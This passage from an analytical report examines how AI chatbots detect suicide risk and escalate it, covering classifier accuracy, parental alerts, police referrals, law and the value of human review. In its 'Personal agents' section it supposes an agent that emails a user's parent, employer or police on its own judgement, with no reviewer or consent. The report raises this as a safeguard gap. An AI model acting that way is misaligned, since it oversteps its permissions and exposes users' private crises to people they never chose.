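None of these methods improves the ranking. An AUROC of 0.54 in psychiatric settings would stay at about 0.54, and only a new model or new information could raise it. Staff also have to recalculate any cut-off afterwards, as with OxSATS.

Before anyone can repair a model, they have to notice the drift.

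| What staff track | When they know | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data, average score, number of alerts | Same day | Broken data feeds, new codes, different patients | A change in risk among people whose records look the same |
| A reviewed sample of flagged chats | Days | More false flags | Conversations that the classifier no longer flags |
| Recorded attempts compared with predictions | Months | Changes in the base rate or slope for attempts | Attempts treated elsewhere; drift specific to deaths |
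| Deaths compared with predictions | Often more than a year | Changes in the base rate or slope for deaths | Small changes, and changes in small groups |

For chats, reviewing 200 flags would estimate the PPV to within about 7 percentage points, enough to notice a fall from 59% to 42%. Missed cases are much harder to find because, in the same example, there are only 75 among nearly a million unflagged users, so a random sample of 10,000 would probably contain one or none. Companies therefore also need fixed test sets to run after every update, and a second, more sensitive classifier to choose which unflagged conversations people should read.

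The main obstacle to checking whether a model still predicts suicide deaths accurately is the time needed to collect enough data. If a model correctly predicts an average of 20 deaths among flagged patients, chance would produce 10 or fewer only about 1% of the time. REACH VET's flagged group has three or four suicides within 30 days of each monthly run, so even this national programme would need about six months of data to detect that the rate had halved, and about two and a half years to detect a fall of a fifth. Cause-of-death data also take time to reach researchers, because each US state releases its records on its own schedule.

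Checking a model's accuracy takes even longer for small groups. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET* reported an average of 0.6 suicides a month among high-risk veterans involved with the legal system, across about 150 facilities combined. At that rate, staff would wait almost three years to observe 20 deaths.

Suicide attempts accumulate much faster than deaths. The test of the 2018 models on later visits included 9,109 attempts and only 356 deaths. But the attempt models kept their accuracy in that test while the death models lost some of theirs, so a health system that monitored only attempts would have missed the decline.

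## What are AI systems allowed to do on their own today?

Chatbot companies let software act alone at levels 1 and 2, where it changes only the conversation. OpenAI and Meta, which describe their procedures in the most detail, say that a person reviews a flagged chat before anyone else hears about it. Few laws require that review, so it depends mostly on company policy.

| Level | Current practice | Does a person judge the case first? |
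|---|---|---|
| 1. Reply or show a helpline | ChatGPT, Meta AI and Ash point users to crisis lines | No |
| 2. Restrict or reroute the service | ChatGPT switches models and blocks unsafe replies | No |
| 3. Notify a contact the person chose | ChatGPT's Trusted Contact | Yes |
| 4. Notify someone the person did not choose | Alerts to parents about chats with ChatGPT or Meta AI | Yes |
| | Alerts to parents about Instagram searches | Unclear |
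| 5. Send police or emergency services | Referrals from Facebook posts | Yes, when Facebook described the system in 2018 |
| | School alerts that go straight to police at weekends | Not always |

### Helplines, rerouting and blocked replies

AI systems give out helpline numbers without anyone reviewing the case first, because a number is useful only if it arrives with the reply. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) explains that ChatGPT is trained to refer people who express suicidal intent to the 988 line in the United States, Samaritans in the UK, and an international directory elsewhere. The model that writes the reply therefore also determines whether to include the number, and there may be no explicit cut-off for outsiders to inspect.

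Two other mechanisms work at level 2. Classifiers automatically block replies that break the model's safety training, with stricter settings for minors and logged-out users. OpenAI admitted that some harmful replies got through because the classifier underestimated their severity. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) also describes a router that moves the parts of a conversation showing acute distress to a different model.

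Even these mild interventions often go wrong. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched for 13- to 17-year-olds in August 2026 (*ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). ChatGPT gave a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), though the nonprofit's clinical experts judged that none of the 30 called for one. It also gave no resource of any kind in 12% of its replies to prompts about suicide and self-harm that did call for one. A needless phone number does little harm by itself, but Common Sense Media worries that teenagers who see too many will stop reading them.

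### Trusted Contact, step by step

Trusted Contact, which OpenAI began to introduce in May 2026, is the clearest example of a level 3 intervention. It is optional and works as follows:

1. An adult user names one other adult in the ChatGPT settings.
2. That person receives an invitation and has a week to accept. If they don't, the user can choose someone else.
3. Automated monitoring flags a conversation that may indicate a serious safety concern.
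4. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
5. A small team of trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers think the concern may be serious, the contact receives a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or the app.

The contact receives a notice that suicide came up in a potentially concerning way and a request to check in, but no details or transcript from the chat.

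According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, no conversation goes to human review under this feature, and no contact is notified, unless the user has first received the warning in step 4. The warning gives the user a chance to call the contact first. The user can also remove the contact at any time, presumably even during the review. But people the classifier wrongly flags also get the warning, and some may write less openly afterwards.

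OpenAI stresses that the feature is not an emergency service, but an alert can still lead to an emergency call. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* tells contacts to call the emergency services if they think the person may be in immediate danger. The contact has to decide this without having read the conversation. Knowing the user may make up for this, since a contact can phone and ask, which a reviewer can't. But if the user doesn't answer, a frightened contact has little except the alert to go on.

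The one-hour aim may also be hard to meet. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read, though a different team may handle Trusted Contact.

Few people may know about ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer opened a new account and saw no mention of it. When she asked ChatGPT's voice mode about it, the chatbot suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work in voice mode and that adoption was "good", but gave no numbers. ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature to someone who types about suicidal thoughts, but that is late to start setting it up, because another person has to accept an invitation first.

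Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins would prefer OpenAI to offer all users the option of naming a trusted contact before any emergency. People in peer support groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside had asked for much the same thing, a contact they could set up while thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, is less sure that the option will reach those who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts, because people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others. Any opt-in system has this limit, because it depends on people being willing to involve someone else, and many are not.

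### Alerts to parents

Parents can receive alerts about a teenager's use of ChatGPT once they link their accounts. The teenager has to agree to the link and can end it at any time, but ChatGPT then notifies the parent. Each teenager can link to only one parent or guardian and cannot choose an aunt or a friend's mother instead. These alerts therefore belong at level 4, although the teenager has more say than a pupil whose school monitors a laptop.

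OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* says that trained reviewers will evaluate serious concerns about self-harm or disordered eating before an alert goes out. In July 2026, OpenAI extended its alerts to cases in which it deactivates a teenager's account over violent threats or acts (*Why teens deserve access to safe AI*, 2026). OpenAI says only that the review process for those cases "may differ".

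The guidance on parental alerts does not promise teenagers the warning that adults get from Trusted Contact. In one test by Common Sense Media, ChatGPT told a 16-year-old's account that it would not contact parents, although the accounts were linked and alerts were on. A teenager who believed this could confide something without realizing that their parents might be told.

Meta began to send similar alerts in July 2026 to parents who use Instagram's supervision tools. *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* describes a dedicated AI system that looks for chats in which a teenager refers, even subtly, to hurting themselves. A person reviews every flagged chat before an alert goes out. But Meta says it will do this review while it continues to improve its detection, which leaves room to drop the review later.

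An older Meta alert tells parents when a teenager repeatedly searches Instagram for terms related to suicide or self-harm within a short time. Meta does not promise that a person will review these searches. If nobody does, the alerts are already autonomous interventions at level 4, based on a much weaker signal than a conversation. Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) reports that Meta's alerts covered Instagram, Facebook and Meta AI by late October 2026.

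Meta and OpenAI both say they would rather raise a false alarm than stay silent. Meta will alert a parent even if the teenager's intent is ambiguous, and accepts that some alerts will be unwarranted. OpenAI took the same position when it introduced parental controls in 2025. This may be right when parents respond with a calm conversation, but neither company explains how it weighs the risk to teenagers whose home is part of the problem, for whom an alert could do more harm than not sending one.

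Other companies do less or restrict minors' access. In early November 2026, Google's Gemini filtered its replies to children but had no way to report a chat to parents. Schenck (2026) reported in *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm* that Google appeared to be building this feature. Anthropic admits only adults to its Claude app, so notifying parents is less relevant. In late 2025, it described a classifier that shows a banner with crisis resources, which is level 1. Character.AI, whose users talk to fictional characters, ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025. This level 2 restriction applies to a whole age group, so it requires no prediction about any individual.

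Some mental health apps made for teenagers go further. In earlier evaluations by Common Sense Media, explicit disclosures to such apps led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. The organisation does not name the apps there or say who decided to call. A small app can perhaps afford to have staff ready for this, but it would be far harder for a service with a billion weekly users.

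### How often do the parental alerts work?

In one of its two tests of ChatGPT's parental alerts, Common Sense Media created more than a dozen free teen accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent's account. Testers played four invented teenagers, one suicidal, one who self-harmed and two with eating disorders, in conversations that lasted from under five minutes to an hour. All the conversations contained explicit disclosures, but no parent account received an alert.

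The other result came from the organisation's standard mental health prompts, which testers entered over several weeks on paid accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| | Before the August 2026 launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts entered | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that psychiatrists thought called for a crisis resource | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts received | 2 | 2 |
| Delay | 3 hours and 3 days after the first serious disclosure | Within an hour of testing on the topic |

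One of the two alerts after the launch was about disordered eating, and the other was about suicide or self-harm. Neither showed the parent when the conversation had taken place.

After seeing a draft, OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can be sent. It later added this requirement to a help page, which now gives the delay as up to a few hours. Common Sense Media found that some of its new accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stood by its conclusion that alerts depend on a history of worrying conversations and not on how serious any one of them is.

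That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the accounts that produced alerts differed from the new ones in several ways besides their history. They were paid, testers used them for weeks, and they had been linked for long enough. Two of the four invented teenagers had eating disorders, and OpenAI did not launch alerts for eating disorders until September 10, so any conversations about them before that date could not have triggered one.

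The sample is also small. If 13 new accounts were eligible and none produced an alert, the true alert rate for such conversations could still be as high as about 25%, or 46% if only six had been linked for long enough. Even at those rates, a parent who expects an alert in most serious cases would be mistaken. The linking delay is another gap, since a worried parent may link the accounts on the same evening that an alert is needed.

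The 990 prompts came from a single account, so the two alerts do not mean that the system caught 0.2% of crises. A parent would not want 541 separate alerts about one child, so it is fairer to count each account or each episode as one case. That leaves far too few cases for a meaningful percentage. For the same reason, two alerts in 450 prompts do not show that the system became twice as sensitive after the launch.

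The test measures misses, so it cannot give a PPV. Calculating one would require many ordinary teenage accounts, most with no sign of a crisis, and a count of the alerts their parents received. OpenAI and Meta could publish an approximate PPV now, because their reviewers already sort real concerns from false ones. The share of flags that reviewers reject would give a rough PPV for the software, and follow-up questions to parents would give one for the alerts. None of the company documents described here contains either figure.

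Critics have mostly asked for numbers other than the false-alert rate. When ChatGPT for Teens launched, Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, asked how many families had linked accounts, how long alerts took and how often the system failed to send one. These are good questions, but a company could miss fewer cases simply by alerting more parents. Without a published false-alert rate, nobody outside the company would know whether false alerts had increased as a result.

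The parents of many teenagers also get no alerts, either because they have not linked an account or because their child registered as an adult and OpenAI's software has not detected the child's age. Testers at Common Sense Media entered about 1,000 prompts over seven days on accounts registered to 19-year-olds, and wrote about middle school and being 13. ChatGPT sometimes gave the right age in its replies but never moved an account to the teen version.

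### Police and emergency services

OpenAI's published position on calling the police about self-harm has become less clear. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy. Human reviewers could refer a case only if someone other than the user was in imminent danger of serious physical harm.

A month later, OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* left room for an exception. It said the company was working out when to contact police or other emergency services about a teenager, for example if there was an imminent threat to life and nobody could reach a parent.

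The most recent policy statement is OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026). It commits the company to notifying law enforcement when an in-depth investigation finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. For people at risk of self-harm, it describes only how ChatGPT offers crisis resources and, in the most serious cases, directs them to emergency help. It neither repeats nor withdraws the 2025 exclusion of self-harm cases from police referral. Users therefore cannot tell from it whether a conversation about suicide could lead to a police visit, though OpenAI has not published a description of any system that would send police without review.

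Meta already alerts emergency services to posts that suggest a credible risk of suicide, and made more than 19,000 such referrals worldwide in 2025. This is about 52 a day, compared with roughly ten a day in 2018, though the earlier figure left out some regions and some kinds of report. Meta is now building the same ability for adults' and teenagers' conversations with Meta AI. In its announcement, Meta promises that people will review chats before it alerts parents, but does not promise the same before it contacts emergency services.

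The change from posts to chats matters for the PPV because other people can report a post or reply that the writer is joking, but nobody else reads a chat. People also use chatbots to explore thoughts they would not publish, so a flag of the same accuracy may concern people at much lower immediate risk. The 19,000 referrals don't show whether this is the case, because Meta gives no figures with them on how the wellness checks ended.

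### Personal agents

Company escalation policies are written for alerts that the company sends. A personal agent could also send one, through accounts that the user has connected. With access to the user's email and address book, it could write to a parent, an employer or a doctor because it had concluded that the user was in danger. This could happen without anyone designing it as a safety feature, if the agent had a tool that sends messages and a general instruction to look after the user's interests.

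Such an email would be an autonomous intervention at level 4, or level 5 if it went to the police. It would bypass every safeguard in Trusted Contact: the recipient would not have agreed to be a contact, no reviewer would have read the conversation, and the message could quote it in full.

Existing protections were built mainly for chat. For example, OpenAI's alerts about disordered eating do not cover ChatGPT Work, its product for carrying out tasks, or Codex, its coding tool. Teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's can use ChatGPT Work's web browser unless the parent turns it off. A company that wants a person to review a suicide risk before a third party learns of it would have to enforce that review in the tools that send messages as well as in its own alert system.

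### American law

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

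The statute effectively requires autonomous intervention at level 1, since no company could have a person approve each referral before the chatbot replies. It does not require operators to tell a relative or the police, nor does it set conditions for doing so without human review. A user harmed by a violation can sue, which gives companies a reason to refer too many people, because the law penalizes missing referrals but not needless ones.

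From July 2027, operators must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referrals they issued, and they must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation. The office will learn how often chatbots intervene at level 1, but it won't be able to calculate the PPV from these reports, because operators do not have to report how many referrals went to people who needed them.

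New York's law on AI companions, in effect since November 2025, similarly requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. It too leaves decisions about levels 3 to 5 to the company.

Illinois took a different approach in August 2025 with a law that bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions and requires a licensed professional to review and approve any treatment recommendation that AI generates. The law applies to therapy and does not settle whether a general chatbot may notify someone about a user in crisis.

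For level 5, the federal Stored Communications Act permits but does not require a provider to disclose the contents of communications to the authorities if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure. Courts have not settled how far the act covers conversations with a chatbot. A classifier's score alone probably would not count as a company's good-faith belief, particularly if the company knew that most such flags were wrong.

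### European law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, comes closest to a general rule against AI systems acting without human review. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Sending police to someone's home would almost certainly meet that test, while showing them a helpline number is very unlikely to. The article does not make clear whether alerting a parent would meet it.

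Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. For contracts and consent, the person keeps the right to contest the decision and to have a human intervene. The person can exercise that right after the event, but this does little to help if their mother has already received the message.

The rules are stricter for health data, which a conversation about suicidal thoughts would normally contain. An automated decision may be based on such data only if there are suitable safeguards and either the person has given explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest allows it. A version of Trusted Contact without reviewers might therefore be lawful for adults who had clearly agreed to it. Software that alerted a stranger or the police without consent would need a specific law authorizing it.

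Article 22 of the GDPR has no exception for protecting someone's life. The GDPR does allow personal data to be processed to protect "vital interests", which OpenAI mentions as a possible legal basis for handling a trusted contact's data in exceptional cases.

A decision may still count as automated even if a person reviews it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a company whose reviewers approved almost every flag might still be making automated decisions.

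The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, avoid trusting it too much, override its output and stop it. The act does not generally require them to approve each output beforehand, so a high-risk system could act first and be corrected later.

A chatbot's crisis classifier is not clearly high-risk under the EU AI Act. The high-risk category includes many medical devices, as well as systems that evaluate emergency calls or dispatch emergency services. This could cover a tool that sends responders by itself, but the Act's high-risk rules do not mention software that shows a helpline or alerts a relative.

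As adopted in 2024, the act applied these duties from August 2026 to the listed uses and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Companies planning an autonomous system therefore need to check the amended timetable, but in many cases the duties would still leave them free to act without prior review.

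### Medical regulators and clinical guidelines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device according to its intended use. It has authority over a chatbot marketed to treat depression, but usually not over a general assistant, even if many people use it for emotional support. The FDA had not authorised any mental health devices based on generative AI when its advisory committee met to discuss them in November 2025.

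American law also exempts some software that supports health professionals, provided the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A tool that acts on a patient directly could not use this exemption, because no professional is there to do that review. The FDA has not set a general rule on when a mental health chatbot may contact a third party or how accurate its flags must be.

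In its 2022 guideline on self-harm, NICE tells clinicians in England not to use risk assessment tools, or categories such as low, medium and high risk, to predict suicide or repeated self-harm. It also tells them not to use these tools or categories to decide who gets treatment or who can be discharged. Clinicians should instead assess what the person needs and how to keep them safe.

The NICE guideline does not bind chatbot companies, and it does not forbid software from recognising that someone is writing about suicide and offering a helpline. The guideline is harder to reconcile with a system that scores users and alerts a human only about those above a cut-off, if the score is meant to predict who will die. A health service in England that used such a system to ration follow-up after self-harm would be going against NICE's advice to its clinicians, even if a person approved each decision.

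## What does human review add?

Human review works as a second test, given only to people the software has already flagged. It raises the PPV if reviewers reject a larger share of false flags than of true ones, but it takes time, and reviewers also reject some true cases.

### The gain from a second test

In the earlier example, a chatbot had one million weekly users, 1,500 of whom expressed suicidal planning or intent. A classifier with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity flagged 11,410 users. Suppose the company sends every flag to reviewers, who approve 80% of the true flags and reject 90% of the false ones.

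| | Flags from the classifier | Alerts left after review |
|---|---|---|
| True | 1,425 | 1,140 |
| False | 9,985 | about 1,000 |
| PPV for expressed planning or intent | 12.5% | 53% |

Before review, the odds that a flag is true are about 1 to 7. A reviewer's approval has a positive likelihood ratio (LR+) of 0.80 / 0.10 = 8, which raises the odds to 8 to 7, or a probability of 53%.

The reviewers also reject 285 true cases. The classifier missed another 75, so nobody receives an alert about 360 of the 1,500 users (24%). The 285 can still get a helpline number, because the chatbot shows it before anyone reviews the conversation.

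At five minutes a case, the reviewers need about 950 hours a week, the work of 24 full-time staff. Raising the classifier's specificity to 99.9% would reduce the flags to 2,424 and the review time to about 200 hours, and the PPV after review would be 92%.

Review improves the prediction of death much less. If 0.06% of correctly flagged users die by suicide within the week, as assumed earlier, about one in 3,100 approved alerts would concern someone who dies by suicide in that time.

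### When reviewers repeat the classifier's mistakes

The calculation assumes that reviewers judge each case independently of the classifier. But an ambiguous passage of fiction may mislead both, or a reviewer may approve a flag simply because the software raised it. Because the queue contains only flagged cases, a reviewer who always defers to the classifier approves every one.

| Share of flags on which the reviewer repeats the classifier's judgement | True alerts | False alerts | PPV |
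|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,140 | 999 | 53% |
| 10% | 1,169 | 1,897 | 38% |
| 25% | 1,211 | 3,245 | 27% |
| 50% | 1,283 | 5,492 | 19% |
| All | 1,425 | 9,985 | 12.5% |

Even at 10%, the number of false alerts nearly doubles. Fewer true cases are lost, but a company could also achieve that by skipping review, which would cost less.

Research on face recognition gives some evidence that people and software make the same errors. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026), 801 untrained people looked at pairs of faces, including pairs that commercial software had wrongly matched. They caught many of the false matches, but fewer of those that the software still made at its strictest settings. They did not know what the software had decided, so deference cannot explain the result. The false matches that remain at a strict threshold seem to be harder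 for people too. If the same is true of chats, the 92% above is too optimistic, because the false flags left by a better classifier would be harder for reviewers to catch.

### How well do reviewers agree?

Nobody appears to have published the sensitivity and specificity of the people who review chatbot flags. Studies of agreement between reviewers give some idea of how accurate they might be, since two reviewers who disagree about a case cannot both be right.

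In *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025), four trained counsellors at a German crisis service rated the same 100 chat histories. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.91 for low risk, 0.67 for moderate, 0.63 for high and 0.76 for very high. They agreed completely on whether someone heard voices but only moderately on hopelessness (0.62), which takes more interpretation.

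At Sahar, an Israeli online crisis service, volunteers sorted chats into non-suicidal, general risk and imminent risk during the conversation. *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning* (Levi-Belz, Grimland and colleagues, 2025) reports that psychologists who later rated 600 of the transcripts on a similar scale, without seeing the volunteers' labels, agreed with them fairly well (kappa = 0.73). *Comparing structured versus unstructured suicide risk assessment* cites an experiment with written case descriptions in which agreement was weaker. Psychotherapists agreed poorly with one another, especially about moderate risk, and were only moderately consistent in their own ratings.

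A company reviewer's task is easier in one respect, because the reviewer only has to decide whether to send an alert. *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment* notes that raters agree more often on whether to intervene than on an exact risk category. But much of that agreement comes from clear cases, and a sensitive classifier sends reviewers many unclear ones.

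An older study allows a rough comparison with the assumed 80% and 90%. *Detecting suicidality among adolescent outpatients* compared treating clinicians' judgements with structured interviews by trained raters. The interviews found suicidal thoughts or acts in 62 of 218 adolescents. The clinicians had recognised 32 of these and had also recorded suicidality in 23 of the other 156, which gives a sensitivity of 52% and a specificity of 85%. Reviewers with that accuracy would raise the PPV in the chatbot example to only 33% and reject almost half of the true cases. Recognising a plan that someone has written down should be easier than drawing it out of a teenager in an appointment, so this comparison is probably pessimistic.

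Training and detailed instructions reduce disagreement between reviewers but do not remove it. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, trained clinicians used a detailed rubric to rate how safely chatbots had replied, and reached an alpha of 0.77. A language model using the same rubric agreed with the clinicians' consensus at 0.81. A second model could do some of the reviewing, though its errors might overlap with the classifier's more than a person's would.

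All of this concerns what a person is expressing now. Reviewers who tried to predict what the person will do would face the same limits as clinicians, whose predictions of self-harm have a positive likelihood ratio (LR+) of only about 2.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports the most relevant experiment. In it, 438 clinicians and 516 other people read summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line and decided whether to send medical help or the police. They were told to choose the police only if they thought the man in crisis might turn violent.

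Participants' odds of choosing to call the police were 2.7 to 3.8 times as high when an AI system recommended it as when the system recommended medical help. One version of the system recommended the police more often for Black and Muslim men. Participants who used that version also chose the police more often for these men, although participants without AI advice had shown no such bias. Clinicians were about as susceptible as other participants.

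When the system only flagged a risk of violence and did not recommend an action, its bias no longer affected the decisions. The study was an online survey with invented cases, but it suggests that a review screen should describe what the software found and leave out any recommendation to alert someone.

Other experiments have found that faulty AI advice has large effects on professionals. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study of 27 radiologists who believed they were using a new AI product to rate mammograms. When its suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. Explanations may not help much. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11 percentage points. Showing the clinicians what the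 AI had based its advice on did not significantly protect against this.

In an experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that AI had extracted from company reports. Participants corrected fewer errors when a correction required extra work, so a company that makes reviewers write a justification for rejecting a flag, but not for approving one, is likely to get more approvals. Bonuses for accuracy made no consistent difference, and people who were sceptical of AI caught more mistakes.

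Automation bias may be less of a problem among specialists doing their usual work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, and all four had experts performing tasks that fitted their jobs. Many of the nine used online workers with little reason to be careful. This favours crisis counsellors over general content moderators as reviewers, provided they have enough time. *The humanitarian AI paradox* warns that time pressure may increase automation bias.

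### When most flags are false

Reviewers may also miss real cases. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) discusses experiments in which people search images for a target, such as a weapon in luggage. When researchers made targets rarer, the share that people missed rose from 10% to as much as 30–40%. The targets were no harder to see, but people demanded more evidence before reporting one. Professionals showed the same pattern as novices.

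In the chatbot example, one flag in eight is true, which is rare by the standard of these experiments. If reviewers missed 35% of true flags instead of 20%, they would wrongly reject about 500 a week instead of 285. That increase would be a measurable form of the alert fatigue schools have described.

Reading a conversation differs from searching an image, however, and the effect depends on feedback. When targets are rare, people who learn after each decision whether they were right tend to become stricter about what they count as a target. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead began to count more borderline cases as targets. Chat reviewers seldom learn what happened to a user, so their standards could shift in either direction. In visual search, a short block of practice with many targets and immediate feedback made people less likely to miss targets afterwards.

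### Crisis services that combine software with counsellors

The best-documented system of this kind ran at Cerebral, a US company that provides online mental health care. Software scanned patients' messages every ten minutes and posted possible crises to a channel that specialists monitored (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, 2023). The specialists reviewed each flag before anyone acted on it, and other staff still read the messages that the software did not flag.

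In October 2022, patients sent 102,471 messages, of which about 0.5% needed a specialist's attention for suicidal thoughts, self-harm, domestic violence or thoughts of killing someone. The software found 97.5% of these, with a PPV of 66%. Both figures may be somewhat high, because the specialists knew the software had flagged a message when they judged it, and a missed crisis counted only if other staff noticed it.

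| Service | What the time covers | Before the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral | Patient's message to specialist's decision | More than 9 hours on average | Daily median of 8–13 minutes |
| Crisis Text Line (US) | High-risk texter's wait | Median of 8 minutes | Median of 3 minutes |
| ReachOut forum (Australia) | Crisis post to moderator's reply | Median of 2 hours 23 minutes | Median of 29 minutes |

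At Cerebral, specialists took a median of no more than a minute to deal with a flag once it appeared. Nearly all the remaining delay came from the software's ten-minute schedule. But the specialists received only about 25 flags a day.

The improvement at ReachOut, a youth mental health service, may have had other causes. In *Improving Moderator Responsiveness in Online Peer Support Through Automated Triage*, Milne, McCabe and Calvo (2019) found that the software had no significant separate effect on how quickly moderators replied to crisis posts, after accounting for how busy the forum was and how many moderators were active. Moderators answered about 81% of crisis posts before the software was introduced and 82% after staff had trained with it, so about 18% still went unanswered.

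These times end when a trained person responds, not when a relative receives an alert or an ambulance arrives. OpenAI has published a target of under an hour for alerts to a chosen contact, but no measured times.

Crisis services also talk with the person before deciding whether to involve the authorities. *Text Psychometrics* describes how Crisis Text Line's counsellors ask about suicidal thoughts, plans, means and whether the person might act within 48 hours. If the risk seems high, a supervisor joins. The supervisor may call emergency services if the person is in immediate danger and the conversation neither calms the crisis nor produces a safety plan. Sahar's volunteers involve the police or child protection only after a licensed supervisor agrees during the chat. These steps probably filter out many false alarms that a reviewer with only a transcript would pass on, though neither source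 measures how many.

### Should companies remove the reviewer?

The strongest argument for skipping human review is the volume of flags. For a company with 800 million weekly users, checking every flag from the example's classifier would take about 19,000 full-time reviewers at 99% specificity and still about 4,000 at 99.9%.

Human review is also hardest to staff overnight, when many people need help. Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* describes midnight to 6 a.m. as the service's high-volume period. According to *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk*, counsellors for text services are in short supply and at risk of burnout, and people who read distressing chats all day without being able to reply might fare worse. If a flag waits until morning for review, the response can come too late to help.

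Delay is a weaker argument against review when staff are on duty, as the one-minute delay at Cerebral shows. Privacy can be an argument for or against review. Review exposes the conversations of almost 10,000 wrongly flagged users to a stranger each week. Without review, an automatic alert system would tell the relatives of all those users that their family member might be suicidal. With review, this would happen to about 1,000 of the users if reviewers were as accurate as assumed.

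The main argument for keeping a reviewer is that a person can look for context that a classifier misses and, if the service allows it, ask the user. Teismann and colleagues note that many suicidal patients want to talk about their thoughts in detail, and cite an initial study in which inviting patients to tell the story of their crisis reduced suicidal thoughts more than a standard risk assessment did. Such an interview usually takes about ten minutes, so talking to the 2,139 users whose flags remained after the first review would take about 360 hours a week. If each conversation lasted 37 minutes, the average for a Sahar chat, it would take about 1,300 hours a week.

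A chatbot can also ask questions, and the answers could give reviewers better information. But only a human reviewer can take responsibility for a decision to call the police, and only if the job allows it. *From model failure to system harm* cites recent work arguing that a clinician's presence is not enough without the knowledge, time and authority to overrule the software. A reviewer who has seconds per case and approves nearly everything adds delay but little judgement.

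### Review before an action and audit afterwards

Human review can stop a mistake if it happens before the AI acts. Finding the mistake in a later audit may help future users, but not the person already affected.

Audit is the better choice for level 1, because a helpline number has to arrive with the reply and an unnecessary one does little harm. Audit also suits most level 2 interventions, because the company can quickly undo a switch to a more cautious model. But if a restriction is long, the user should at least be able to get a person to reconsider it soon.

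A person should review actions at levels 3 to 5 beforehand, because a message to a parent or a police visit cannot be undone. At level 3, the user has chosen the contact and agreed to the alerts, so it may be enough for a trained reviewer to read the conversation. At levels 4 and 5, the reviewer should also try to speak with the user when possible and safe. At level 5, involving a supervisor, as crisis services do, is a sensible minimum.

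Companies that review flags in advance still need to audit their reviewers' decisions, including the flags they reject. In the example, reviewers reject about 9,270 flags a week, and 285 of them (3%) are true. If a second group of reviewers read 500 rejected flags and made no mistakes, they would find about 15 true ones. To detect automation bias, the company could also mix some unflagged conversations into the queue and hide the software's flags. Reviewers who approve the same conversation more often when they can see a flag are relying on the software.

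## How high must the risk be before an AI may act without review?

Acting on a flag without review makes sense only if the expected benefit outweighs the expected harm. The more an intervention harms people who don't need it, the more likely it must be that the flagged person does.

### The threshold probability

Let p be the probability that a person with a flag is a true case. Acting on a case does a net good of B compared with doing nothing, and acting on a non-case does a harm of H. The expected value of acting is:

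p × B − (1 − p) × H

This is positive if:

p > H / (H + B)

The fraction on the right is the threshold probability, at which acting and not acting are equally good. It depends only on the ratio of H to B, so nobody has to measure either on an absolute scale.

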